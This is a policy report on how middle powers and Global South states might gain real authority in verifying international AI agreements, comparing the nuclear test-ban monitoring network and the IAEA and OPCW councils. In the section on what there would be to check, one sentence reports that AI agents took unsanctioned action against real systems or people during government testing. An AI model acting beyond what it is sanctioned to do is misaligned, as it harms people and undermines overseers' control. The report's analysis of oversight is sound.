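# How middle powers and Global South states could hold real verification authority in AI governance

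## What verification authority is and when it is token

Verification means checking whether a state or company is following a rule it has accepted, without relying on trust. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have depended on it for decades. No comparable system exists for artificial intelligence, though researchers have begun to design one in case governments agree to limit or supervise the most capable models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

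The companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) are mostly in the United States and China, as is most of the compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Any other country could sign an AI agreement, sit on its council and vote on its budget, yet still learn only what the US government, the Chinese government or the companies choose to tell it.

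Verification authority is the power to decide what inspectors measure, to obtain data and enter sites, to start an inquiry, to judge compliance, and to set or trigger consequences. Authority is token when a formal seat or right cannot change any of those decisions, or when a leading power can withdraw it at will. Even the two leading governments do not hold all of this power. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private companies decide what frontier AI gets built, how fast, with what safeguards, and when the public gets it.

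### Middle powers and the Global South

A middle power here means a state that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI but has enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to influence how the world governs it. Chatham House, the London think tank, uses the term similarly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines middle powers by industry instead of wealth. To qualify, a jurisdiction must have a significant market, regional influence or regulatory activity, but no home company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. France and Canada qualify because Mistral and Cohere are both estimated to have used less compute than that. Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions, also qualify.

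The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It overlaps with the middle powers, since India and Brazil belong to both. China often counts itself as a member, but this report treats it separately as one of the two AI leaders. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), written at Fudan University in Shanghai, defines the group as countries outside the core of AI production, infrastructure and rule-making, and sorts them by what each can do and what each wants.

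Most African Union members are "development-first" states, with limited means and a strong interest in farming, health and schooling. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN is "rule-balancing": it uses flexible, non-binding guidelines to avoid choosing between American, European and Chinese rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are "sovereignty-shaping", with a large enough market, or enough money or diplomatic reach, to push their own agendas. Pacific and Caribbean island states are "external-embedding": they borrow rules from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body because they lack the staff to write their own. Cai and Guan made "medium-high" the top capability tier and left out "high" because virtually no country in the group comes near the two leaders in every area.

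That typology describes policy. For verification, it matters at least as much what a country physically holds:

- Some states supply the chip industry. Europe, Japan and South Korea provide lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory on which American technology depends, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Several of these are chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that withholding the product would hurt the leading powers.
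- Others, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, run AI safety or security institutes, government bodies that test models and research their risks.
- The EU, India and Brazil have large markets, and can attach conditions to selling in them.
- Many states have almost no compute. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres in all of Africa at about 260, and only about 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet.

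Hosting part of the AI industry does not by itself give a government control over it, and neither does being home to the companies involved. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records who takes part in each across 47 countries and territories. Companies with Swiss headquarters supply nine of the elements, but only one is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while its own companies supply one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States and similarly concludes that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreigners run the data centre. American and Chinese laws also compel companies from those countries to hand over data on government request, wherever the servers are.

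### Where the compute and the developers are

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. *Geopolitics of AI* gives the group's latest estimates of each country's share, from October 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, counts releases of "notable" models, which are hand-picked and include many below the frontier.

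| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | UK $5.9 billion | Cai and Guan |
| Data centres of all kinds | about 4,440 | about 370 | Germany and the UK about 500 each | Cai and Guan |

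The American lead in compute is growing. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, using Epoch's data, that the United States took 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because it relies on weaker chips.

Some of the rows can be misleading. Brookings warns that the Chinese investment figure leaves out much state-directed money. It also cites a later model count from South Korea's science ministry, which gives 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The data-centre row would put Germany ahead of China, so it is a poor guide to AI capacity. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, which once led in supercomputing, had become marginal in the large chip clusters used for AI.

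Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Attempts to catch up are also concentrated, with the Middle East and East Asia accounting for more than 80 percent of the investment in national AI projects tracked in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS.

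### What there would be to check

Nobody knows yet what an AI agreement would contain, but the candidates are fairly clear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts with data centres. Inspectors would need to account for everything that known AI data centres are doing, and check that no one has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips, that could do the forbidden work.

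Chips therefore come first, and tracing them is already hard. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. Its median estimate is that chips smuggled through 2025 made up roughly a third of China's total compute. An agreement that relied on each country's own declarations would be subject to errors of that size.

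Rules might also cover training runs, the long computations that produce a model, by capping their size or requiring safety tests above some threshold. Other rules might cover what the finished model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. States might also have to report incidents, including near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, on which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

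Verification depends on monitoring, the continuing collection of data. Public data is not enough. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. Engineers have proposed ways to get better evidence, including logs kept on the chips and taps on the cables between them, but some of the proposed methods are hard for a third party to check.

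### Six questions

Whether a state has a real say in such a system depends on several separate powers. The six questions below were written to compare the cases that follow, and do not come from any treaty or established theory. A right counts only if a state could use it when a leading power objects.

1. Who designs the measurements? The choice of unit can settle much of the result. A rule that counts chips makes China look nearly twice as large as a rule that counts performance. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's law on frontier models starts at ten times that.
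2. Who gets the raw data and can enter sites? A summary from the inspected party is a different thing from the logs. On-site inspection, a visit to check a declaration or a suspicion, is the corresponding right for buildings.
3. Who can start an inquiry? A state with a suspicion and no way to trigger an investigation has to persuade someone who may prefer not to know.
4. Who judges compliance? The verdict may belong to a technical staff, a vote of members, a court, or the two leading powers alone.
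5. Who imposes consequences? Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on what it finds.
6. Will the authority last? A leading power may be able to cut off the money, the access or the mandate. The risk is a live one, since in June 2026 a US directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a leading power can disregard rules precisely when they matter most if the states behind those rules have no computing capacity to fall back on. That may be too gloomy as a general law, since states honour many rules that nobody could force on them. But it does explain why the last question, on durability, belongs on the list, because a state could do well on the first five and still lose all its authority very quickly.

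A state can have a vote but none of these powers. Suppose forty countries sign a treaty that forbids any training run above a set size without prior safety tests. One of them, a mid-sized country with good universities and a single modest data centre, wins a seat on the council, where its vote counts the same as America's. Newspapers then report that a site in one of the two leading states is drawing far more electricity than its owner has declared.

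Suppose a country's delegate to an AI treaty council asks whether a site has broken the treaty's limit on computing operations. Experts from the two leading powers wrote the annex that sets out how to count operations, and the council may "take note" of it but not amend it. The company's logs go to the host government, which sends the council a two-page summary. Only states with a data centre above a certain size may request an inspection, and the delegate's country has none. A committee of the two leading powers decides by consensus whether anyone has broken the treaty. The delegate proposes a resolution of concern, which passes 31 to 4 but is not binding. A week later, the host government says it is reviewing the yearly voluntary grant that funds most of the secretariat's budget.

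The delegate voted, and even won. On all six questions, the country had nothing.

### Why share authority, and why not

One argument for sharing verification authority is legitimacy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for substantive participation by countries at different stages of development, and notes that decision-making power remains highly concentrated in a few countries. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. No African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that such exclusion reinforces itself, because the countries with resources write standards that then favour them.

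Fairness aside, an agreement to limit AI would need customs officers in Malaysia and regulators in the Gulf to do the tedious work of enforcing it. Governments that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to enforce them, and some would see a chance to attract business by ignoring violations.

Exposure to harm is a second reason. Developers determine what a model can do when they train it, and a system built on that model in Nairobi or Lima inherits the result. Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as having to govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. If a model makes it easier to start an epidemic, the epidemic will not stay in the country where the model was built. People who bear such a risk have a claim to see the evidence about it, and that claim means little if the party creating the risk chooses what they see.

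Mistrust between the United States and China also gives both a reason to want outside inspectors. If only the two rivals can accuse each other of cheating, even true accusations will look self-serving. Inspectors from countries with less at stake could deliver a verdict that both governments, and everyone else, would find harder to dismiss. The difficulty is finding such countries. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter telling signatories of a wider American AI statement that Pax Silica membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters, which reported the draft, could not establish whether it would be sent, but a government that received such a letter would be more hesitant to rule against the United States.

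Opponents of sharing verification authority usually argue first that it would expose secrets, and this is a serious concern. Anyone who copies a frontier model's files can run the model on suitable hardware, and no later agreement can recover the copy. Inspectors may learn enough from verifying a training run to help someone repeat it, and every additional nationality on the team gives foreign intelligence services another person to recruit. Wide access could therefore spread the capability that the agreement is meant to contain. Governments that foresee this will refuse to sign, leaving no verification authority to share. An information barrier, which is a device or procedure that answers an agreed question about a secret object without revealing the secret, would ease the problem, but both the owner and the inspector would have to trust it.

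Another worry is that a council may move too slowly, whereas two governments that want a deal can negotiate it directly. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a council took three years to agree on a threshold, the world would by then have about 36 times as much compute as when the talks began. Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions generally need a crisis, and recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no appetite or money for an ambitious new body.

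For many states, the hardest objection to answer is that they lack the competence to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a violator could be a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. A ministry with a handful of engineers will not catch such a violator, and may certify as clean something that a better-equipped inspector would have questioned. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. Many governments also have other priorities. Cai and Guan write that many countries in the Global South see crop warnings, public health and digital identity as more pressing than catastrophic risks from frontier models. A verification right is also token if nobody has the staff or the will to use it, even if it is written into a treaty.

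These objections apply more to some of the six questions than to others. Secrecy is a strong reason not to give raw logs to forty governments, but a weak reason to stop any one of them from demanding an inquiry. Delay is a concern if a council must vote on every threshold, but a standing inspectorate with fixed triggers might well move faster than two rivals negotiating each visit. Competence depends partly on money and partly on access, since no country learns to evaluate models it never sees. Small states could also pool their experts. The objections are strongest for judging compliance, because whoever judges needs both the sensitive evidence and the skill to interpret it.

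## The nuclear test ban and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996 but which has never entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. It was aimed at the few states that had nuclear weapons or could soon build them, since only they had weapons to test. Yet states without nuclear weapons did much of the work of designing its verification system, and the treaty gives each of them the same raw monitoring data as the United States.

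### A committee of seismologists

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so checking a test ban depends largely on telling the two apart. In the 1950s, the governments that carried out tests also held most of the evidence. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives an example from 1957, when the United States held its first fully contained underground test. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the blast no farther than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 km, based on a rather doubtful reading from Alaska.

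Experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva the next year and discussed a network of about 170 control posts. The Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 suspicious events a year unexplained, while the Americans estimated 100. The difference mattered because each unexplained event could be a reason for inspectors to visit.

Sweden was well placed to do better. VERTIC's *Science a force multiplier for disarmament* (2019) describes how the Swedish defence research institute, which had once worked on a nuclear bomb, began supplying technical information to the country's disarmament diplomats in 1972. Many former weapon researchers moved to the new work. Two young researchers there, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left a 1973 meeting of experts convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate.

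The Geneva disarmament conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its job was to specify a world network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. It did not negotiate a ban. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Both superpowers sent experts, as did countries including Egypt, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru.

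The group then tested its design in three large trials, mostly on natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations sent short measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mainly over the links that weather services used.
- In 1991, they also sent full recordings of the ground's movement. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from these first two trials.
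- From January 1995 to February 2000, more than 50 countries took part in a trial with a single prototype centre in Arlington. Its bulletins listed 99,212 events.

The third trial was already running while diplomats negotiated the treaty. The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR (1996) attributed seismology's lead over other monitoring methods largely to the group. By the time the superpowers wanted a treaty, states that could not have forced a design on them had spent two decades helping to build one, and no other design was as far along.

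American money still mattered a great deal. The United States hosted the last trial's data centre and had paid for the large seismic array in Norway that NORSAR is named after.

### Six governments offer to monitor a halt

In October 1985, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to stop nuclear testing for twelve months. According to a Tass report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), they also offered to help arrange third-party verification if verification was the obstacle.

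The six leaders wrote twice more in early 1986. That August they met at Ixtapa, in Mexico, and adopted a separate document on verification measures, which four of them sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1986). In their message to Reagan after the summit, *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno*, they thanked him for answering with detailed ideas on nuclear testing. But the Soviet Union had already suspended its tests, and the United States drew protests by refusing to join it, as Peace Magazine's *Recent Months in Review* describes. In January 1988 the six proposed that the United Nations monitor a ban instead, as NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call* reported from Stockholm. The two superpowers never gave the six the monitoring role they had offered to play.

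The offer could have worked only if verification was the main obstacle to a halt in testing, and it probably was not. The Oslo peace institute PRIO notes that researchers later compared the Norwegian array's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that the array had picked up every test. This suggests that outsiders could have monitored an honest halt quite well, though it does not prove that cheating was impossible, because a government trying to hide a test might have muffled it. The six were competent to help with monitoring but had no way to make Washington want their help.

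### How the network works

Treaty negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994. Negotiators made seismic monitoring the core of the network and added three other technologies. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an observer's account of the talks, gives the numbers they agreed on.

| Station type | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves travelling through the ground |
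| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | The same, as a second tier |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air; 40 also detect gases such as xenon |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere |

The monitoring network has 321 stations, and 16 laboratories analyse samples from its radionuclide stations. Host countries own and operate the stations under the authority of the treaty organisation's secretariat. The organisation pays to build and run most of them, though it covers fewer of the costs of the auxiliary seismic stations. Members contribute on the UN scale, under which richer countries pay more, so a poor country can host a station without paying its full cost.

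The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A single station's recording gives little information about where a signal came from, so the centre compares the times at which the same wave reached several stations and works out the location, depth and size of the event. Analysts then review the automatic results and issue bulletins.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires the secretariat to give every member "all data, both raw and processed", and equal and timely access to everything it stores. A government that distrusts the data centre's bulletin can therefore reanalyse the original recordings.

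A member state needs trained people to interpret the monitoring data. Many countries have a national data centre, often within a seismological or nuclear institute, that receives the data and analyses it for the government. The secretariat must share its methods with any member that asks, supply its standard reports free of charge and help countries that need it to install and run stations. Some training began before the treaty existed. Console describes a visiting-scientist programme at the prototype centre in Arlington, and many of the analysts and engineers who trained there went on to support the work in Vienna.

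The richest states still know more than the rest because they have satellites and intelligence services. China and Pakistan fought to keep this intelligence out of requests for inspections. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that it could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". The United States called its right to use the material a "treaty breaker", fearing that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would otherwise tell the Senate that the treaty could not be verified. The United States largely got its way, and the final text allows any relevant technical information that a state has obtained in keeping with international law. A small country can therefore check a claim based on the shared data, but may have to take an American satellite image on trust.

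The network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, although the explosion was small and only about 60 percent of the system was in place. Tibor Tóth, then head of the commission preparing for the treaty, writes in Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) that 20 stations detected it, some seismic and some radionuclide. Seismic waves cross the planet in about twenty minutes, so the seismic evidence arrived almost at once. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, picked up radioactive xenon from the direction of the test. This gas helps distinguish a nuclear test from a large chemical explosion, which can also shake the ground but does not release radioactive xenon.

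North Korea had not signed the treaty and did not let inspectors in. The stations that detected the blast were in other countries, so running them did not require North Korea's permission.

### Thirty votes for an inspection

Distant sensors may leave doubt about whether an explosion was nuclear or exactly where it happened. The treaty therefore lets any member request an on-site inspection in any other member's territory, using the network's data, its own technical information or both. The timetable is strict, because some of the evidence fades:

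1. The head of the secretariat notifies the accused state within six hours and seeks an explanation, which the state must give within 72 hours.
2. The Executive Council, which has 51 members, votes within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 must vote in favour.
3. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request.
4. They send a progress report within 25 days of the vote, and carry on unless a majority of the council stops them.
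5. They may stay for 60 days, or up to 130 if the council agrees. Drilling needs a separate majority vote.

The accused state may shield sensitive places unrelated to the treaty, but must then try to show its compliance in another way. A state that makes a frivolous request may have to pay the costs and may temporarily lose the right to make requests.

No state has a veto on the council. Africa has ten seats, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, the Middle East and South Asia seven, and South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East eight. Together these four regions have 34 votes, enough to approve an inspection without support from Europe or North America. The five declared nuclear powers could cast five votes at most. States outside that group helped design the council. Morocco's ambassador drafted a proposal for 45 seats, and pressure from African and European governments added one for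 each region.

However, abstaining has the same effect as voting against, so 22 members that would rather not offend a powerful state can stop an inspection.

The United States and China, the two powers that now lead in AI, agreed between themselves in August 1996 that an inspection would need 30 votes in the council. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States had ideally wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council objected, while China and several others wanted at least a two-thirds vote in favour, or 34 votes. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority of 26, which China refused. Ramaker had declared his June text final and had refused to reopen it when other governments objected to the preamble and the rule on entry into force, but he reopened it to include the agreement between the United States and China.

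The council and the yearly conference of all members would also judge the result. They have modest powers to punish. The conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty and recommend collective measures to members, and either body can take the matter to the United Nations.

### The veto and the way round it

None of these inspection powers is available yet, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Britain, China and Russia had insisted that every state able to test must join first, meaning the five declared nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. To avoid naming those eight, Britain proposed a list of 37 countries that were to provide certain stations or laboratories for the network. India, which was on the list, withdrew its stations. Ramaker then replaced the list with one that India could not leave so easily, naming 44 states that had nuclear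 reactors and were taking part in the Geneva conference.

During one angry late session, the British ambassador reportedly said that the treaty concerned only the eight and that everyone else was there to share the cost of verification. Japan warned that it would stop paying for the preparations if the treaty took unreasonably long to come into effect.

India then blocked the text, which it could do alone because the Geneva conference worked by consensus. Australia, which some researchers now suggest could specialise in AI verification, found a way round this through the UN General Assembly, which had agreed in December 1995 to return to the subject and endorse a treaty. In the United Nations' *Press Conference on Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by Australian Ambassador* (1996), Richard Butler argued that the agenda item was still open, so Australia had only to ask the Assembly to resume it and win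 a simple majority.

UNODA's *History of the Treaty* confirms that Australia submitted the same text that had failed in Geneva. Butler opposed any amendment because he feared the whole bargain would collapse. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. ScienceBlog (1996), reprinting a UN release, lists India among the votes against and Tanzania among the abstentions, so two of the six governments that had once offered to monitor a halt to testing did not support the ban. Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru had been the first to call for a "standstill agreement" on testing, in 1954.

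Australia's move took diplomatic skill, and without the move the treaty might have stayed in Geneva. But it succeeded against India, with the strongest states on Australia's side. RFE/RL (1996) reported that all five declared nuclear powers thought there was enough support to take the text to New York. The episode does not show that a middle power could use the same route against the United States or China. The Assembly could open the treaty for signature by majority vote, but it could not make any state ratify it.

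At the end of 2008, nine of the 44 had not ratified, according to the foreword to Johnson's book. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea, which has carried out several tests, is also on the list, and its absence helps keep inspectors out of every other country. In the meantime, a preparatory commission runs the stations and the data centre, but it has no Executive Council that could order an inspection.

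### Whether shared data is authority

The non-nuclear states arguably gained little from the monitoring network beyond a very good earthquake catalogue. They cannot send inspectors anywhere, and North Korea kept testing after 2006 even though everyone knew about its tests. The major powers can also manage without the network because they have their own sensors.

Access to the data gives governments more power than that view allows. A government that can examine the recordings itself does not have to choose between an American accusation and a Russian or Chinese denial. It can reject a false charge against a friend, or against itself, and support a true one without seeming merely to follow an ally. A state thinking of cheating has to expect that dozens of governments will hold the evidence, and that a deal with one rival will not silence them all. This power has also lasted. The stations are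 spread across many countries, so no single government can switch them all off, though losing a large contributor's money would hurt the network.

Shared data gives states without nuclear weapons real authority over only part of the verification process. They have secure access to the evidence and some influence over how the network takes its measurements, but the data does not get them into a closed site or oblige anyone to act on it. The lack of site access matters most for very small explosions, whose signals may be too weak or ambiguous to settle a dispute.

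The first difficulty for AI is that training runs, unlike nuclear explosions, produce few signals that can be detected from abroad. An explosion sends waves through rock, water and air, and they cross borders whether or not the government responsible agrees. A large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat, and its buildings and cooling equipment are visible to satellites. These signs can help outsiders find a site or estimate its size, but they do not show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires records or instruments inside the building, and therefore the host government's consent. An AI agreement would depend from the start on this kind of access, which the test-ban treaty has provided for but not delivered in thirty years.

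Sharing the data would also be harder. A seismic recording reveals little about how to build a bomb, so the monitoring organization in Vienna can send it to every member state. Raw training logs are too sensitive to share that way, so governments might have to rely on the output of an information barrier that they had helped design and test, without seeing the logs themselves.

Countries already ran seismic stations to study earthquakes, and Console notes that the last trial's bulletins markedly improved the work of two major earthquake agencies. Governments therefore had a reason to share data for twenty years before there was a treaty to verify. AI companies have no comparable reason to hand over their logs, and they sell much of what they would be sharing.

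## Seats and votes at the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The test-ban treaty's inspection council has never met, so nobody knows how its members would use their votes. Two other inspectorates have councils with long voting records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has policed the worldwide ban on chemical weapons since 1997. Both are often cited as models for AI governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency similar to the IAEA. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from both bodies and notes that they try to spread power by geography as well as by national capability.

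### How developing states won seats in Vienna

The United States negotiated the first draft of the IAEA's statute with seven other governments and sent it to 84 states for comment in August 1955. The draft proposed a Board of Governors with 16 seats. Ten would go to the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help without election, and the full membership would elect the other six. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives, quotes Israel's complaint that no major international organisation had "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body.

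Twelve governments met in Washington in early 1956 to rework the draft statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Brazil and India were the only developing countries among them. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the agency's Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far. India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the group adopted its list after renaming two.

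The final formula gave seats to the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and to the most advanced country in each region not represented among those five. India therefore gained a standing seat for South Asia, and Brazil one for Latin America. The Board grew to 23 seats, and the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, elected ten of them.

Suppliers also won seats. Belgium, which got much of its uranium from its colony in the Congo, argued that there would be no agency without the producers of raw material and that they should be entitled to seats. The statute gave two seats to four producers, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, which took turns holding them. An amendment abolished those seats in 1973. Four years later Niger argued that it would be absurd for the regions with the main uranium producers to have no voice, but it won no concession. Countries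 that make parts for AI chips might note that the suppliers' seats lasted only 16 years.

The General Conference completed the first Board in October 1957. Nine or ten of the 23 members were developing countries, depending on whether Turkey is counted. Africa was poorly represented. South Africa, then under white minority rule, held the standing seat for Africa and the Middle East, and Egypt held the region's only elected seat. Several governments believed that the Washington group had informally promised the region a second elected seat, but Morocco stood for it and lost.

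In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats and guaranteed the region three. At the same meeting it again elected no African state, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". Britain then suggested that two African countries attend Board meetings without a vote until the next conference. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although a few Board members called the arrangement "second-class membership".

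Later amendments gave Africa its own region and brought the Board to its present 35 seats. In 1999 the General Conference adopted another amendment that would raise the number to 43, but it has not taken effect. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 states had done so. The required number also rises as more countries join.

Some members cannot stand for election because no regional group will admit them. Kazakhstan was in that position for more than thirty years until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference, and twelve other members still have no group. Mayhew finds that developing countries have generally pressed for a wider Board, while developed countries have generally resisted or delayed it.

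### Who sits on each council and what they can order

Under the IAEA's current statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region not represented among the ten. In practice, this makes 13 members. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Africa and Western Europe four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two between them, and South East Asia and the Far East one each. The remaining two seats move between regions.

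An elected member must step down after its term, but the Board can designate the same country every year. An American delegate conceded in 1969 that the designated seats already functioned as "11 de facto permanent members". Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides most matters, but the budget and any other matter the Board chooses require a two-thirds majority.

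No member state of the International Atomic Energy Agency can order an inspection. The agency's staff send the inspectors, who have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" covered by safeguards, the agency's system of accounting for and inspecting nuclear material. The inspected state may have its own officials accompany the team, but they must not delay it. A government that suspects its neighbour can pass information to the agency, but the staff decide whether to act on it. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that inspections followed.

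If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. Agency staff may not disclose confidential information they learn on the job, so Board members judge largely on what the staff tell them. Board members have no equivalent of the raw recordings that every party to the test-ban treaty can reanalyse.

The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats. The treaty text in *Article VIII* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives nine each to Africa and Asia, ten to Western Europe and its partners, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Each region nominates its candidates, and the conference of all members elects them. Sixteen of the seats should normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions.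 Industrial weight therefore counts, as it does at the IAEA, but countries are mostly compared with others in their region, which helps countries such as India and Brazil.

The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of its whole membership, or 28 members, to decide matters of substance, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The same would be true under the test-ban treaty.

Starting an inspection works the opposite way from the IAEA. The OPCW's staff cannot ask to investigate a suspicious site on their own authority, as FDD (2021), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out. Any member state can. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX* gives each member the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in any other member's territory. The procedure is fast:

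1. The accuser sends its request to the Council and the Director-General, with the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and starts preparing a team.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it thinks the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
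4. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border. It may protect sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must provide enough access to settle the concern.
5. The team's final report goes to every member of the organisation.

The accuser may also ask to send an observer. The accused can refuse, but the refusal goes into the report.

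An inspection under the test-ban treaty needs 30 votes in favour, while one under the chemical weapons convention goes ahead unless 31 countries vote against it. This difference probably matters more to a small state than the number of seats its region holds, because under the chemical weapons convention, governments that abstain to avoid taking sides help the accuser.

### What the votes add up to

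The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council. They have no veto on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

| | IAEA Board | OPCW Executive Council |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 41 |
| Seats of the permanent five | 5 | up to 5 |
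| Seats of all other states | 30 | at least 36 |
| Votes needed to find a violation | 18 if everyone votes, fewer if some abstain | 28 |
| What prevents a finding | as many votes against as in favour | 14 members who vote no or abstain |
| Votes needed to stop an inspection | the statute provides for no such vote | 31 |

States outside the permanent five could therefore reach a finding of violation on either council without a vote from any of the five. At the OPCW they could also stop an inspection. To prevent the OPCW's Council from finding a violation, the five would need nine other members to vote with them or abstain.

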